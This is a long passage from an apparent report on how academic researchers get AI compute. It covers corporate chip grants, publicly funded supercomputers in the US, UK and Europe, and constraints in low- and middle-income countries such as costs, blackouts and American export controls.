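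Stanford's Marin project also used TPUs from the same programme. Training its 2025 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 12.7 trillion tokens took more than 40 times as much computation as training GPT-J. Renting H100s for the job at October's average price would have cost over $1 million. Even a wealthy university would hesitate to spend that on one open model, so the research in these cases would probably not have happened without the donated chips.

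Such large awards are the exception, and successful applicants can't always get the chips. In a Google Cloud forum post, *Availability of TPUv3 for TRC participants*, one member of the programme described trying for days to start a machine with 256 cores, the same size as EleutherAI's. Every attempt failed with "no capacity", although it had worked well in previous months. TPUs also remain rare in language-processing papers, so the programme has helped some projects a great deal but hasn't become a normal source of compute in that field.

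Build on Trainium has so far produced more tools and experiments than well-known models. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran over 180 experiments on medical ultrasound with 32 Trainium machines, cutting the total training time from months to weeks, according to AWS's *Build on Trainium*. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University improved a Trainium attention kernel in a week. The programme also supported work at the University of California, Berkeley, on Autocomp, the AI kernel-writing system whose TPU results appear in the previous section (Hong, 2026, *We were featured on Amazon News!*). Amazon chose these examples to promote its chip, and it hasn't published how many projects gave up or went back to GPUs.

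### How large the gifts are for the donors

Amazon has set aside a cluster of up to 40,000 first-generation Trainium chips for the programme. At the list price, $110 million would rent all of them for a little over six months. Amazon's real cost is probably lower, because the list price includes profit and the chips are no longer the company's best.

Renting 40,000 of these chips costs about as much as renting 10,700 Trainium2s, which is about 0.4–0.5% of the 2–3 million that Amazon had probably installed by the end of 2025. Anthropic now spends about $110 million a day on compute and infrastructure.

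The size of Google's grant program is harder to estimate. Google's *TPU Research Cloud* describes a cluster of more than 1,000 TPU devices, with thousands of chips. If the cluster has 5,000 chips, Broadcom ships that many new, faster TPUs in about 14 hours. Nvidia doesn't publish how many grants it awards, but even 1,000 professors using eight GPUs each would occupy 8,000 GPUs, less than 0.1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had delivered by the end of 2025.

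These grants therefore barely narrow the relative gap. Donors could expand them using little of their own capacity. Amazon could double its research cluster, and with it the recipients' computing time, by using less than 1% of its Trainium capacity.

### Dependence on the donor

Companies openly expect something in return. In its spring 2026 call, Amazon asked for better ways to write, debug and optimise Trainium kernels, including methods that automatically translate code from Nvidia's CUDA. Academics who win these awards help solve the software problem that keeps other customers away from Trainium. Amazon chose the subject, though the work may also be good science and much of it becomes public.

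Nvidia's grants also require projects that use AI models to include Nvidia's own, such as Nemotron, wherever possible, and other projects to make extensive use of its software. Recipients should describe how Nvidia's products contributed to their results. Students who learn on these tools will probably keep using them in their next jobs.

How far a grant ties a group to the donor depends on the code its members write. A model written in PyTorch or JAX can now move to another company's chips fairly easily, while a kernel written in Amazon's NKI language runs only on Amazon's chips. A group that switches to another company's chips can take an open-weight model it trained on a grant, but less of the work it put into two years of tuning Trainium kernels.

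Companies can also withdraw their support or change its terms. Google's quota is temporary by design, AWS can change the terms of its credits, and Google has already stopped funding free chip-production runs. A PhD lasts several years, so few supervisors would plan a whole thesis around an Nvidia award, which lasts six months and is limited to one per professor per calendar year.

The more serious worry is that researchers will avoid criticising a company whose chips they need, though there is little evidence on this. Amazon does fund work on the dangers of AI. Its responsible-AI awards went to projects on social bias in image generators, the safety of AI agents and harm to young people. However, none of the 34 project titles mentions an investigation of Amazon's own products or conduct. Amazon may have rejected such proposals, or researchers may not have thought it worth submitting any.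 It is unclear from the titles which happened, but either would leave a gap in the research.

In August 2021 Facebook, citing users' privacy, disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements on its site. They lost access to data rather than chips, but a researcher who audits a donor's models could reasonably fear losing computing time as well.

The formal terms offer some protection. Amazon's awards are unrestricted gifts, and the company keeps no intellectual property rights in the results, according to the University at Albany's *Amazon Science*. None of the three published calls requires recipients to get the company's approval before publishing. The donor's main remaining influence is the choice of whom to fund next. Nvidia openly uses this influence on a minor matter, as recipients who fail to report their publications hurt their chances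 of another award.

In NYU's *Amazon Puts $110M Into Academic Generative AI Research*, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at the university, welcomed Amazon's programme but urged academics to work on projects that large companies neglect because they are too narrow, too experimental or hard to sell to shareholders. Google's open-ended programme leaves much more room for such projects than a call for better Trainium kernels does. A group that wants to study the donor itself would be safer using a machine that the donor can't switch off.

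## Publicly funded computers for researchers

Governments also buy AI computers and give researchers free time on them. Researchers apply for an allocation, a fixed number of GPU-hours on a shared machine, and a public body decides who gets one. Some governments instead link regional computing centres or hand out vouchers for commercial clouds, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

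### From a budget to a running job

A publicly funded computer usually takes years to arrive. At London Tech Week in 2026, the British prime minister announced £750 million for a new AI supercomputer. *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the country's science ministry, DSIT, sets out the steps, starting with the search for a host. Research organisations had until 10 August to describe the space, power, cooling and staff they could provide. The ministry will then draw up a shortlist, and the minister will make the final choice from it.

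The ministry buys the hardware separately. It has set aside £150 million for novel inference chips, £250 million for other specialised hardware, and £350 million for established chips, the data centre and its infrastructure. The first part should open in early 2028 with up to 10 megawatts of power, and the rest in the 2029–30 financial year, bringing the total to 20–30 megawatts. Chips will improve a good deal in that time, and buying in phases lets the ministry use newer ones for the second part, but users of the first part will keep the older hardware.

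Once a machine is running, a funder decides who may use it. In Britain this is mostly UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. Its *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, the country's largest public AI computer. Applicants could ask for 50,000 to 1.4 million hours. The largest award is equivalent to 160 GPUs running for a year and would cost about $3.8 million to rent at October's average price. It includes no money, so the winning group needs another grant to pay its researchers.

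Applicants also act as reviewers. Each scores up to five proposals from a separate pool, so that a harsh score can't help the reviewer's own bid. UKRI rejects the application of anyone who doesn't submit reviews on time. It then sorts the proposals into three tiers and gives the top tier its hours first. The middle tier shares what is left, partly by lottery, which is a sensible way to choose between proposals that reviewers can't reliably tell apart.

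Researchers who win an allocation still have to wait for GPUs. On Zenith, a machine that opened to early users in August 2026, a researcher logs in, installs Python packages and uses the scheduling program Slurm to request a number of GPUs for a set time. Slurm starts the job when enough GPUs are free. Small, short jobs often start sooner because they fit into gaps while a large job waits for its chips. According to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, interactive sessions also use up GPU-hours. A student who reserves eight GPUs for a five-hour debugging session therefore uses 40 GPU-hours of the group's allocation, even if the chips are idle for most of that time.

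### NAIRR and ACCESS in the United States

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pools computers that other organisations own. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot that combines time on federal supercomputers with cloud credits and other resources from companies. Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, and NSF now counts more than 25 private partners. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming permanent (Government Executive, 2026). In its first two and a half years, it provided resources to about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states (Bruch, 2026, in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*).

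*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts the pilot's capacity at 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 5,000 H100s. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 3,800 of the faster and more common version of the H100. Divided equally among 900 teams, this is four to six GPUs each, about what a typical academic project already uses. The teams didn't all compute at the same time, so an active team could have had many more, but the pilot was far too small to give every team a large machine.

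In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will coordinate the organisations that provide computers, train users and build a single website for them. The award does not cover research or infrastructure purchases, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so it adds no GPUs. NSF published the call for proposals about a year before San Diego announced the award.

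In 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years. The funding announced so far is much smaller. A new NSF programme offers $100 million for state and regional AI hubs. If the hubs spent all of it on hardware, it would pay for four clusters at the price Harvard is considering.

ACCESS is an older NSF programme for computing in all the sciences. It gives out small allocations quickly and larger ones after competitive review. It has served researchers at more than 2,000 institutions, but use is concentrated at R1 universities. Allen and Taufer report that these universities accounted for about 71% of the users of these national machines and roughly three-quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023.

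Those two figures are close because users at R1 universities averaged only about a fifth more time than users elsewhere. Most of the concentration therefore comes from who applies and gets an account, rather than how much time each user receives. R1 universities also employ more of the people who need supercomputers, so their share would be high even under fair rules. Still, a professor who has never heard of ACCESS, or has no colleague to help with the first application, gets nothing from it.

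The NSF award that supports ACCESS is due to end in 2027, and the NAIRR operations centre is still working out how the permanent resource will run, so a research group planning a three-year project can't be sure which programme will provide its computing time in the final year.

Some states have started their own programmes. New York's Empire AI is a consortium that gives the state's leading universities time on shared machines. California has gone less far with CalCompute, a proposed public cluster for researchers and start-ups. The bill behind it, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Nagar and Eaves point out that the bill set up a group to study the idea and gave few details of the cluster itself.

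### Britain's AI Research Resource

The British government has taken a more direct approach, buying new machines for its AI Research Resource (AIRR). Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Dawn, at Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Zenith joined them in 2026 as part of a £36 million investment meant to increase Cambridge's computing power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026).

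Researchers can start with a small award and apply for larger ones later. The table combines the open access call with the routes in *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Its last column gives the number of GPUs that would use up the award if they ran continuously.

| Route | GPU-hours | Time limit | GPUs running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for first-time users and tests | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Up to 5 |
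| Rapid Access, for small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Up to 9 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 11–34 |
| Open access call (closed July 2026) | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 6–320 |

The consultancy London Economics evaluated the first stage of AIRR for the government in a report published in November 2026. According to *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), the evaluation was very positive and described the speed of the set-up as "remarkable". Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions, an average of almost ten per institution, but well under half of the country's universities took part.

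The evaluation relied partly on a survey of AIRR's users. The vast majority said the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access, and about two-fifths reported that AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. These answers are encouraging, but they leave out applicants whom UKRI rejected and researchers who gave up on the application form, who might judge the effort differently. Users also can't easily know what they would have achieved on other machines.

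London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users in the period it studied. But the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. Both can be true because each call offers a fixed number of hours, which can run out while other parts of the machine are free. London Economics also saw early signs that capacity was becoming a limit as the government began giving time to start-ups through its Sovereign AI fund. One company, Prima Mente, received a million GPU-hours, equal to a hundred full Gateway awards, for a model that diagnoses dementia from blood tests.

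A companion study by another consultancy, Technopolis, forecasts how much AI compute Britain will need, but its hour figures are implausibly high. It estimates current demand at 33–40 billion H100-hours a year. One H100 can provide 8,760 hours a year, so meeting that demand would take around 4 million of them, not far below the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned at the end of 2025. Technopolis estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of the demand, which would be 5–6 billion hours, but Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million. The forecast for 2031 is 1.1 trillion hours, which would require about six times all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025.

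The units may be wrong, but dividing everything by a thousand doesn't fix the problem, because national programmes would then supply only 5–6 million hours, about an eighth of what Isambard-AI alone can provide. The hours are best ignored until someone explains them.

In the study's survey, national facilities provided just under a third of the compute that academic respondents used. The real share is likely to be lower, because Technopolis recruited respondents through an open invitation, which techUK's *Call for input* helped to circulate, and warns that people who already use national machines were probably overrepresented.

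### EuroHPC and its AI Factories

The European Union buys supercomputers jointly with its member states through EuroHPC. EuroHPC has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, which is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Researchers at universities, research institutes and public bodies can apply for free computing time, as can companies that commit to publishing their results.

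In late 2024 EuroHPC added the AI Factories, which combine AI supercomputers with training and support. As of August 2025 the plan was to have 15 of them by 2026 and to buy nine new supercomputers, which would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. Nagar and Eaves note that the AI Factories focus heavily on start-ups and industry as well as researchers. A much larger machine may therefore open near an academic group, but companies may use many of its hours.

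### Apertus, a language model from a public computer

Apertus, a pair of open-weight language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, is one of the best examples of what researchers can do with a public supercomputer. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the models in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained the larger one on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 of the roughly 10,800 Nvidia GH200 chips in the centre's Alps supercomputer.

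The Apertus run is the same size as the 70-billion-parameter run in the earlier cost estimates, which needed 4.4 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. Apertus took about 6 million GPU-hours, so its utilisation was closer to 30%. On 4,096 chips, that is two months of uninterrupted running. Renting H100s for 6 million GPU-hours at October 2026 prices would cost about $16 million.

On tests of general knowledge and everyday reasoning, the larger model came close to Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released 14 months earlier. It was weaker at mathematics and programming. The developers had accepted limits that most companies don't, such as leaving out text from websites that had asked AI developers not to use it. They published the training data and code with the model, so other academics can study how it learned, which is impossible with most company models.

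Apertus depended as much on how Switzerland allocated time on its supercomputer as on the machine itself. Isambard-AI could train the same model with about an eighth of its yearly capacity. But the largest award in the 2026 open access call, 1.4 million hours, would cover less than a quarter of the training run, and the whole call offered only 8 million hours. A British team would need a special allocation, and dozens of smaller projects might have to wait.

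Smaller allocations still allow a group to build models from scratch. UK-LLM, a project at University College London, has used more than 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI to develop language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. Four GPUs would have to run continuously for about 14 years to provide that many hours.

### The machines and their chips

Public machines are large by academic standards but small next to those of the leading AI companies. The table compares several of them with Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that Anthropic now rents and that has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Each GH200 counts as one H100 because its GPU has the same peak speed.

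| Public resource | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Colossus 1 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | 24,000 | 13 |
| Alps, Switzerland | About 10,800 Nvidia GH200s | 10,800 | 28 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | 5,448 | 55 |
| NAIRR pilot, United States | Mixed | 3,800–5,000 | 60–79 |
| Dawn, Britain | 1,024 Intel Max 1550s | Under 1,000 | More than 300 |

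Publicly funded computers look stronger in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, where JUPITER was fifth in the world and Alps tenth in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026). But the ranking is based on a test in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters in physics and climate research but hardly at all in AI. It also includes only machines whose owners submit a result. Microsoft has entered one of its systems, but most of the largest AI clusters are missing.

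Nvidia dominates public machines too. The company says its technology is in more than 400 of the 500 systems, although that count includes networking equipment as well as GPUs. AMD is the main alternative, and its chips power Zenith and Finland's LUMI.

None of the machines in the table relies on a hyperscaler's custom chips. The simplest reason is that governments couldn't buy them. Amazon rents out Trainium rather than selling it, and Google began delivering TPUs to customers' own data centres only after these machines were already running. Public computers also have to serve physicists and climate scientists, many of whom need fast 64-bit arithmetic, while TPUs are built for the lower-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks.

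Software is the other obstacle. A company can port a few important programs to a new chip and run them for years, but a national machine has hundreds of groups with different code. AMD has made this easier by having PyTorch treat its GPUs as if they were Nvidia's, so a program that specifies "cuda" works on both. Cambridge tells Zenith's users that code written for Nvidia chips generally runs unchanged. But one common tool for starting PyTorch jobs currently works on only one Zenith server at a time, so groups that rely on it must launch larger jobs another way.

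Public programmes may become more open to unusual chips. Britain's £150 million purchase is meant for new kinds of inference hardware, and DSIT plans to add a cloud service to AIRR. If Google or Amazon won the cloud contract, British academics might get TPUs or Trainium chips through a public allocation, though they would still have to port their programs.

### How far public machines narrow the gap

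A public allocation can greatly increase how much computing an academic group can do. A Gateway award provides as much computing time as four GPUs running for nearly three and a half months, on better chips than most academics have. Dima Damen's group at Bristol has used 180,000 GPU-hours, or more than five years on four GPUs, to study video of people doing everyday tasks.

Some of this work examines the same kind of model that companies sell. Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, trained language models from scratch on Isambard-AI and found that training on stories about dangerous AI made them behave worse, while stories about well-behaved AI made them behave better. Experiments like this need control over the whole training process, so researchers can't do them by querying a company's finished model.

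But the average share is small. Isambard-AI served around 1,000 projects in its first year, which works out to five or six chips per project. As with NAIRR, sharing the machine equally would give each group little more than a typical academic project already uses. A public computer helps most when the funder gives some groups far more than the average, which makes the rules for choosing those groups very important.

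Those rules tend to favour experienced researchers. Previous GPU use was one of the criteria in the 2026 open access call, and applicants to the earlier Innovator route were expected to have already used a smaller AIRR award. Newcomers could apply, but UKRI treated their first month as a test and held back most of the hours until they had shown that the project worked, for example by using 10,000 GPU-hours (UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*). Using that many hours in a month means running about 14 GPUs continuously, which is hard for someone whose code has only run on four. Project leaders at universities must also be lecturers or hold an equivalent post, so a PhD student needs a supervisor willing to lead the application.

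UKRI has good reasons for some of this. A faulty program on 100 GPUs wastes 2,400 GPU-hours a day that another group could have used. The Gateway route also lets beginners gain the experience that larger awards require. Someone with a good idea and no track record can eventually get a larger award, but only after at least one extra round of applications, and by then a company may have published the same result.

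Public computers also fall further behind those of the leading companies every month until the government pays for an upgrade, because the companies keep buying new machines. In the year after November 2025, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500 and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Neither machine became slower, so their users still had as much computing power as before.

Britain plans such an upgrade and aims to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030. The unofficial website *UK public-sector AI compute* gives the target as 420 "AI-exaflops", or 420 × 10^18 operations per second. At an H100's normal 8-bit speed, this would be about 212,000 chips. But suppliers often double the quoted speed by assuming that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. On that basis, the target is about 106,000 H100-equivalents, close to twenty times Isambard-AI's 5,448.

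Reaching the government's target of 106,000 H100-equivalents will take more than the £750 million machine. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200, the machine's 30 megawatts would power about 36,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the target, although the chips of 2029 should be more efficient. Even if the government reaches the target, all of Britain's public AI computers together will have about a third of the capacity that Colossus 1 has now.

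A twentyfold increase in five years is equivalent to 1.8-fold growth a year. The leading company systems have grown 2.7-fold a year, which would make them more than 140 times as fast in five years. If both trends hold, a British researcher in 2030 will have access to a far better public machine than today's, but the ratio of the largest company system's speed to the public machine's will be seven times what it was in 2025.

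## Access for researchers in low- and middle-income countries

Most of the public computers described above serve researchers in the countries that paid for them. A professor in Kenya or Bangladesh usually has to buy hardware locally, rent it from abroad or win a grant from a company. Price, customs charges, power cuts, payment systems and American export law all affect which of these options is realistic.

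### Where the chips end up

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries, including Japan, the Gulf states and all of Europe, share the remaining 18%.

The estimate, published in October 2026, combines customs records with data on domestic production. Customs records are useful because most AI servers cross at least one border between the factory and the data centre, but countries record the same shipment differently. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that China lists the country where goods were made, while Taiwan lists the country it ships them to. A server sent from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears as Taiwanese in China's records and as bound for Malaysia in Taiwan's. Customs codes also group AI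 servers with ordinary ones.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about how much compute China has. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of around 2 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the 20 million in the world at the time.

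Customs data also don't show who uses a chip. A data centre in Malaysia may mainly serve tenants in China, and a researcher in Nairobi may be using a GPU in Iowa.

Zoe Jay Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at the University of Oxford checked the customer websites of nine large cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe to see where each offered AI chips that anyone could rent at the end of 2024. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the companies' 225 cloud regions, or clusters of connected data centres, had AI accelerators. These regions were in 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to inference. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one. An earlier New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, gives 32 countries, the figure that most people quote.

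The nine companies have about 70% of the global market, according to the study's abstract, reposted as *人工智能计算主权*. The count excludes smaller local providers, private data centres and university machines. It also gives every region equal weight, whether the region has a few dozen accelerators or tens of thousands. The table compares the count with two estimates of computing power.

| Measure | United States | China | All other countries |
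|---|---|---|---|
| Compute received since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Cloud regions with AI accelerators, end of 2024 (Oxford) | 20% | 17% | 64% |

The European Union has 27 AI cloud regions and the United States has 26, according to the Oxford count. Cloud companies put a modest number of chips near customers in many countries but build their largest sites in a few.

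AI research is much less concentrated than compute. India now produces 7.6% of the world's AI papers and the United States 7.3%, according to ORF Middle East. A country can evidently publish many papers without hosting much compute, although paper counts don't measure how many GPUs each paper needed.

### The claim that only 5% have enough

Articles about African AI often say that only 5% of the continent's AI researchers have the compute they need. The United Nations Development Programme popularised the figure in 2024. It appears to come from a survey of people who use Zindi, an African platform for data-science competitions.

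If so, the respondents were practitioners of all kinds, including students and company employees, not just researchers. Zindi's users also aren't a random sample of practitioners. Many are still learning and have no employer's hardware to use, which would make the 5% too low. The platform also misses people whose internet connection is too poor to take part, which would make the figure too high.

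The meaning of "need" is just as uncertain, because it depends on what each respondent wants to do. Even at Harvard, many researchers might say they don't have enough compute. The 5% figure is reasonable evidence that shortages are very common among African practitioners, but it doesn't measure how much compute they have, and it can be compared with another continent only if a survey there asks the same question.

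Hardware counts also suggest an extreme shortage. In 2025 the Kempner Institute alone had more computing power than all African-owned facilities combined, according to a survey of large supercomputers that the New York Times article cites. Such a survey misses small university clusters, but the Kempner's cluster has only about 1,100 GPUs even after its 2026 expansion.

### Buying and running a machine

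An H200 costs about $30,000 at the University of Arizona's price, which is about a third of annual GDP per person in the United States and nearly 12 times GDP per person in Bangladesh. Local grants tend to reflect local salaries, but Nvidia's customers pay in dollars. Even the cheapest machine in the academic training tests, which had four RTX 3090s, cost about $13,000.

Import charges can raise the price further. Members of the World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement charge no tariff on most computers, but some large middle-income countries, including Brazil, have not joined. Value-added tax and clearance fees may apply in either case. If all these charges add 30%, the $13,000 machine costs $16,900, and a group with $13,000 can afford only about three GPUs.

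The machine then needs reliable electricity. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024*. At that rate, the 18-day Pythia-1B run on four A100s would be interrupted about four times. If the machine saved its progress every hour, blackouts would waste about 44 hours of computing a year. The time without power probably matters more. If each blackout lasted four hours, the machine would be off for 348 hours a year, or 4% of the time.

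A group can accept a 4% loss, but a shared cluster that shut down so often would annoy all its users, so it needs batteries and a generator. Diesel power usually costs far more than grid power.

### Renting from another country

A job on a rented GPU keeps running during a power cut at the researcher's office. Renting also avoids import duties, but most cloud companies expect a card that can pay in dollars. In 2022 several Nigerian banks limited foreign spending on ordinary naira cards to $20 a month. Massed Compute charged $2.73 an hour for an H100 in October 2026, and at that price $20 would buy about seven hours.

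Exchange rates are a problem even when a researcher's payment card is accepted. If a currency loses a third of its value against the dollar, a grant in that currency buys a third fewer GPU-hours. AWS's prepaid reservations are especially awkward for universities with strict currency rules.

Distance from a data center matters less for research than for commercial products. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, while a training run can take place on another continent without slowing down, as long as its data is there too. But uploading one terabyte of data takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and more than nine days at 10.

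Qhala, a Kenyan start-up that is building a language model for African languages, rents computing power from data centres outside Africa. Its employees do much of their work in the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster, the NZ Herald reports. Its founder, Shikoh Gitau, calls proximity "essential". For an academic group that uploads a dataset once and runs experiments on it for months, a better internet connection would probably help more than a nearby data centre.

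Some data can't leave the country. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes control of cross-border data flows as one way states try to exercise sovereignty over AI. A hospital that must keep its scans within national borders can't upload them to a GPU in Europe, so researchers who want to use the scans need a local machine, even if it's a modest one.

### American export controls

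On 19 November 2026, the United States changed its rules on selling AI chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to three groups of countries that already faced export restrictions, and to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The three groups cover China and other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Libya and Sudan, but also countries like Egypt and Pakistan. The Commerce Department added the other five because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass chips on, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

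For much of Africa and South Asia, the result is more lenient than the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. Kenya wasn't on that rule's list of countries with open access to chips. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 and has now formally withdrawn most of it.

The rule makes it harder for universities and other institutions in the five added countries to own advanced chips, but they can still rent them from American companies. A Brazilian university that orders a server with eight H100s, for example, now depends on the seller getting a licence. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so Google and Amazon can still bring chips into their own data centres in Brazil if the exporter reports the shipment.

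Suppliers have reacted cautiously. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Universities with small, harmless orders may face the same delays as companies suspected of smuggling.

The new rule also covers remote use. American regulators have held since 2009 that renting out computing power isn't an export, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the rule narrows this position without abandoning it. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing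 performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. A typical academic project with four GPUs uses about half a per cent of that.

### Inside Bangladesh's universities

For *Bangladesh's AI Readiness*, Sultana, Samad and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 students and 9 teachers from five leading programmes at four universities, as well as 25 people working in Bangladesh's computing industry. They also examined the courses, staff and facilities of 35 programmes.

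Several students had learned AI only as mathematics. One could derive by hand the algorithm that trains a neural network but said of the degree, "We never trained a model, never interacted with real datasets". Another couldn't finish a project because they lacked a decent computer and enough storage. Some graduates had similar problems at work. A junior developer who had never used GPUs on a real project missed a deadline after trying to run models on a weak machine, and the company brought in someone else.

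One teacher said the university had so few GPUs because the managers who allocate money often come from other fields and don't see why computer science needs expensive hardware. The teacher added that older departments, such as physics, get priority for funds and space. The better universities have adequate internet and backup power, but most of their PCs are too old for modern models. Private universities in the study had far more resources than public ones, even the leading Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology.

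The interviews are good evidence of how a shortage affects teaching and research, but they can't establish how many Bangladeshi researchers it affects. Sultana and colleagues, who themselves work in or closely with Bangladeshi universities, deliberately chose people with relevant experience. Fifty-nine interviews of at least 45 minutes would last more than 44 hours, but they report only about six hours of recordings, so many of the findings presumably come from field notes.

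More GPUs would solve only part of the problem. In Bangladesh, teachers had little chance to update their skills, and students said that places in research groups often went to people with high first-year marks or the right connections. Channing and Ghosh (2025) argue in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that social and institutional factors like these are often the main limit on what scientists can do with AI. In Bangladesh, these factors and the hardware shortage reinforce each other, because a university without anyone who has trained a large model has nobody to argue for the hardware.

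### Custom chips from a distance

A university in a poor country can buy a used Nvidia card and put it in a desktop computer. It can't do this with a TPU or Trainium chip, because Google and Amazon run nearly all of these in their own data centres or those of very large customers. As custom chips take a larger share of production, a smaller share of the world's accelerators will reach the second-hand market.

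The owner's cloud is therefore usually the only way to use a custom chip, and its data centers are seldom nearby. The Oxford study covered both Google and Amazon, so at the end of 2024 neither was renting out custom chips in Africa, except possibly in South Africa, or in South America, except possibly in Brazil. Both companies offer custom chips in fewer regions than Nvidia GPUs. Most of the regions with custom chips are in the United States, and others are in Europe and the richer parts of Asia and the Pacific.

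Researchers can use TPUs remotely, and Google's TPU Research Cloud gives free time to successful applicants from any background. For someone in Nairobi, this removes the costs of a chip, import duty and a generator. The researcher still needs a working payment card for charges the programme doesn't cover and may have to port some software. Researchers can't use the TPUs for data that must stay in their country.

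### Compute delivered in India and Africa

India has the largest compute subsidy programme of any lower-middle-income country. The government helps researchers and companies pay to rent GPUs from approved Indian providers, rather than building one national computer. By late 2025 it reported about 38,000 GPUs in the scheme, which users could rent for an average of roughly 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour. That is a little over a quarter of Massed Compute's price for an H100, though the Indian average includes cheaper chips.

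The 38,000 figure counts GPUs that providers have agreed to offer, not GPUs that universities have received. The best-known early allocation went to a start-up, Sarvam AI, which was to get about 4,000 H100s for six months to train Indian language models. That would come to some 17 million GPU-hours, twice what Britain offered in its 2026 open access call. A small academic group may benefit more from the low hourly price, which it can pay in rupees to a company in its own country.

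Cassava, a technology company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, has the most prominent plan to expand AI compute in Africa. In 2025 it was preparing to open a data centre with hundreds of Nvidia chips, the first of five across the continent in a $500 million programme. At the earlier estimate of $45 billion per gigawatt, $500 million would pay for about 11 megawatts, or around 13,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are as efficient as Nvidia's GB200. This would be slightly more compute than Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has, and less than 1% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

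Cassava expected to meet only 10–20% of the region's demand, and at least 3,000 start-ups had expressed interest. These figures describe a plan, and its effect on access will depend on how many chips and GPU-hours reach users. Academics will have to compete with paying companies for those GPU-hours unless a government or donor reserves some for researchers.

Where companies have published lists of grant recipients, few of the recipients are in poorer countries. None of the 34 Build on Trainium awards from the autumn 2025 call went to a university in a low- or middle-income country. Nvidia's grants exclude universities that don't train PhD students. Google's programme is open to all, but its open eligibility doesn't show how many researchers in Africa or South Asia have used it.

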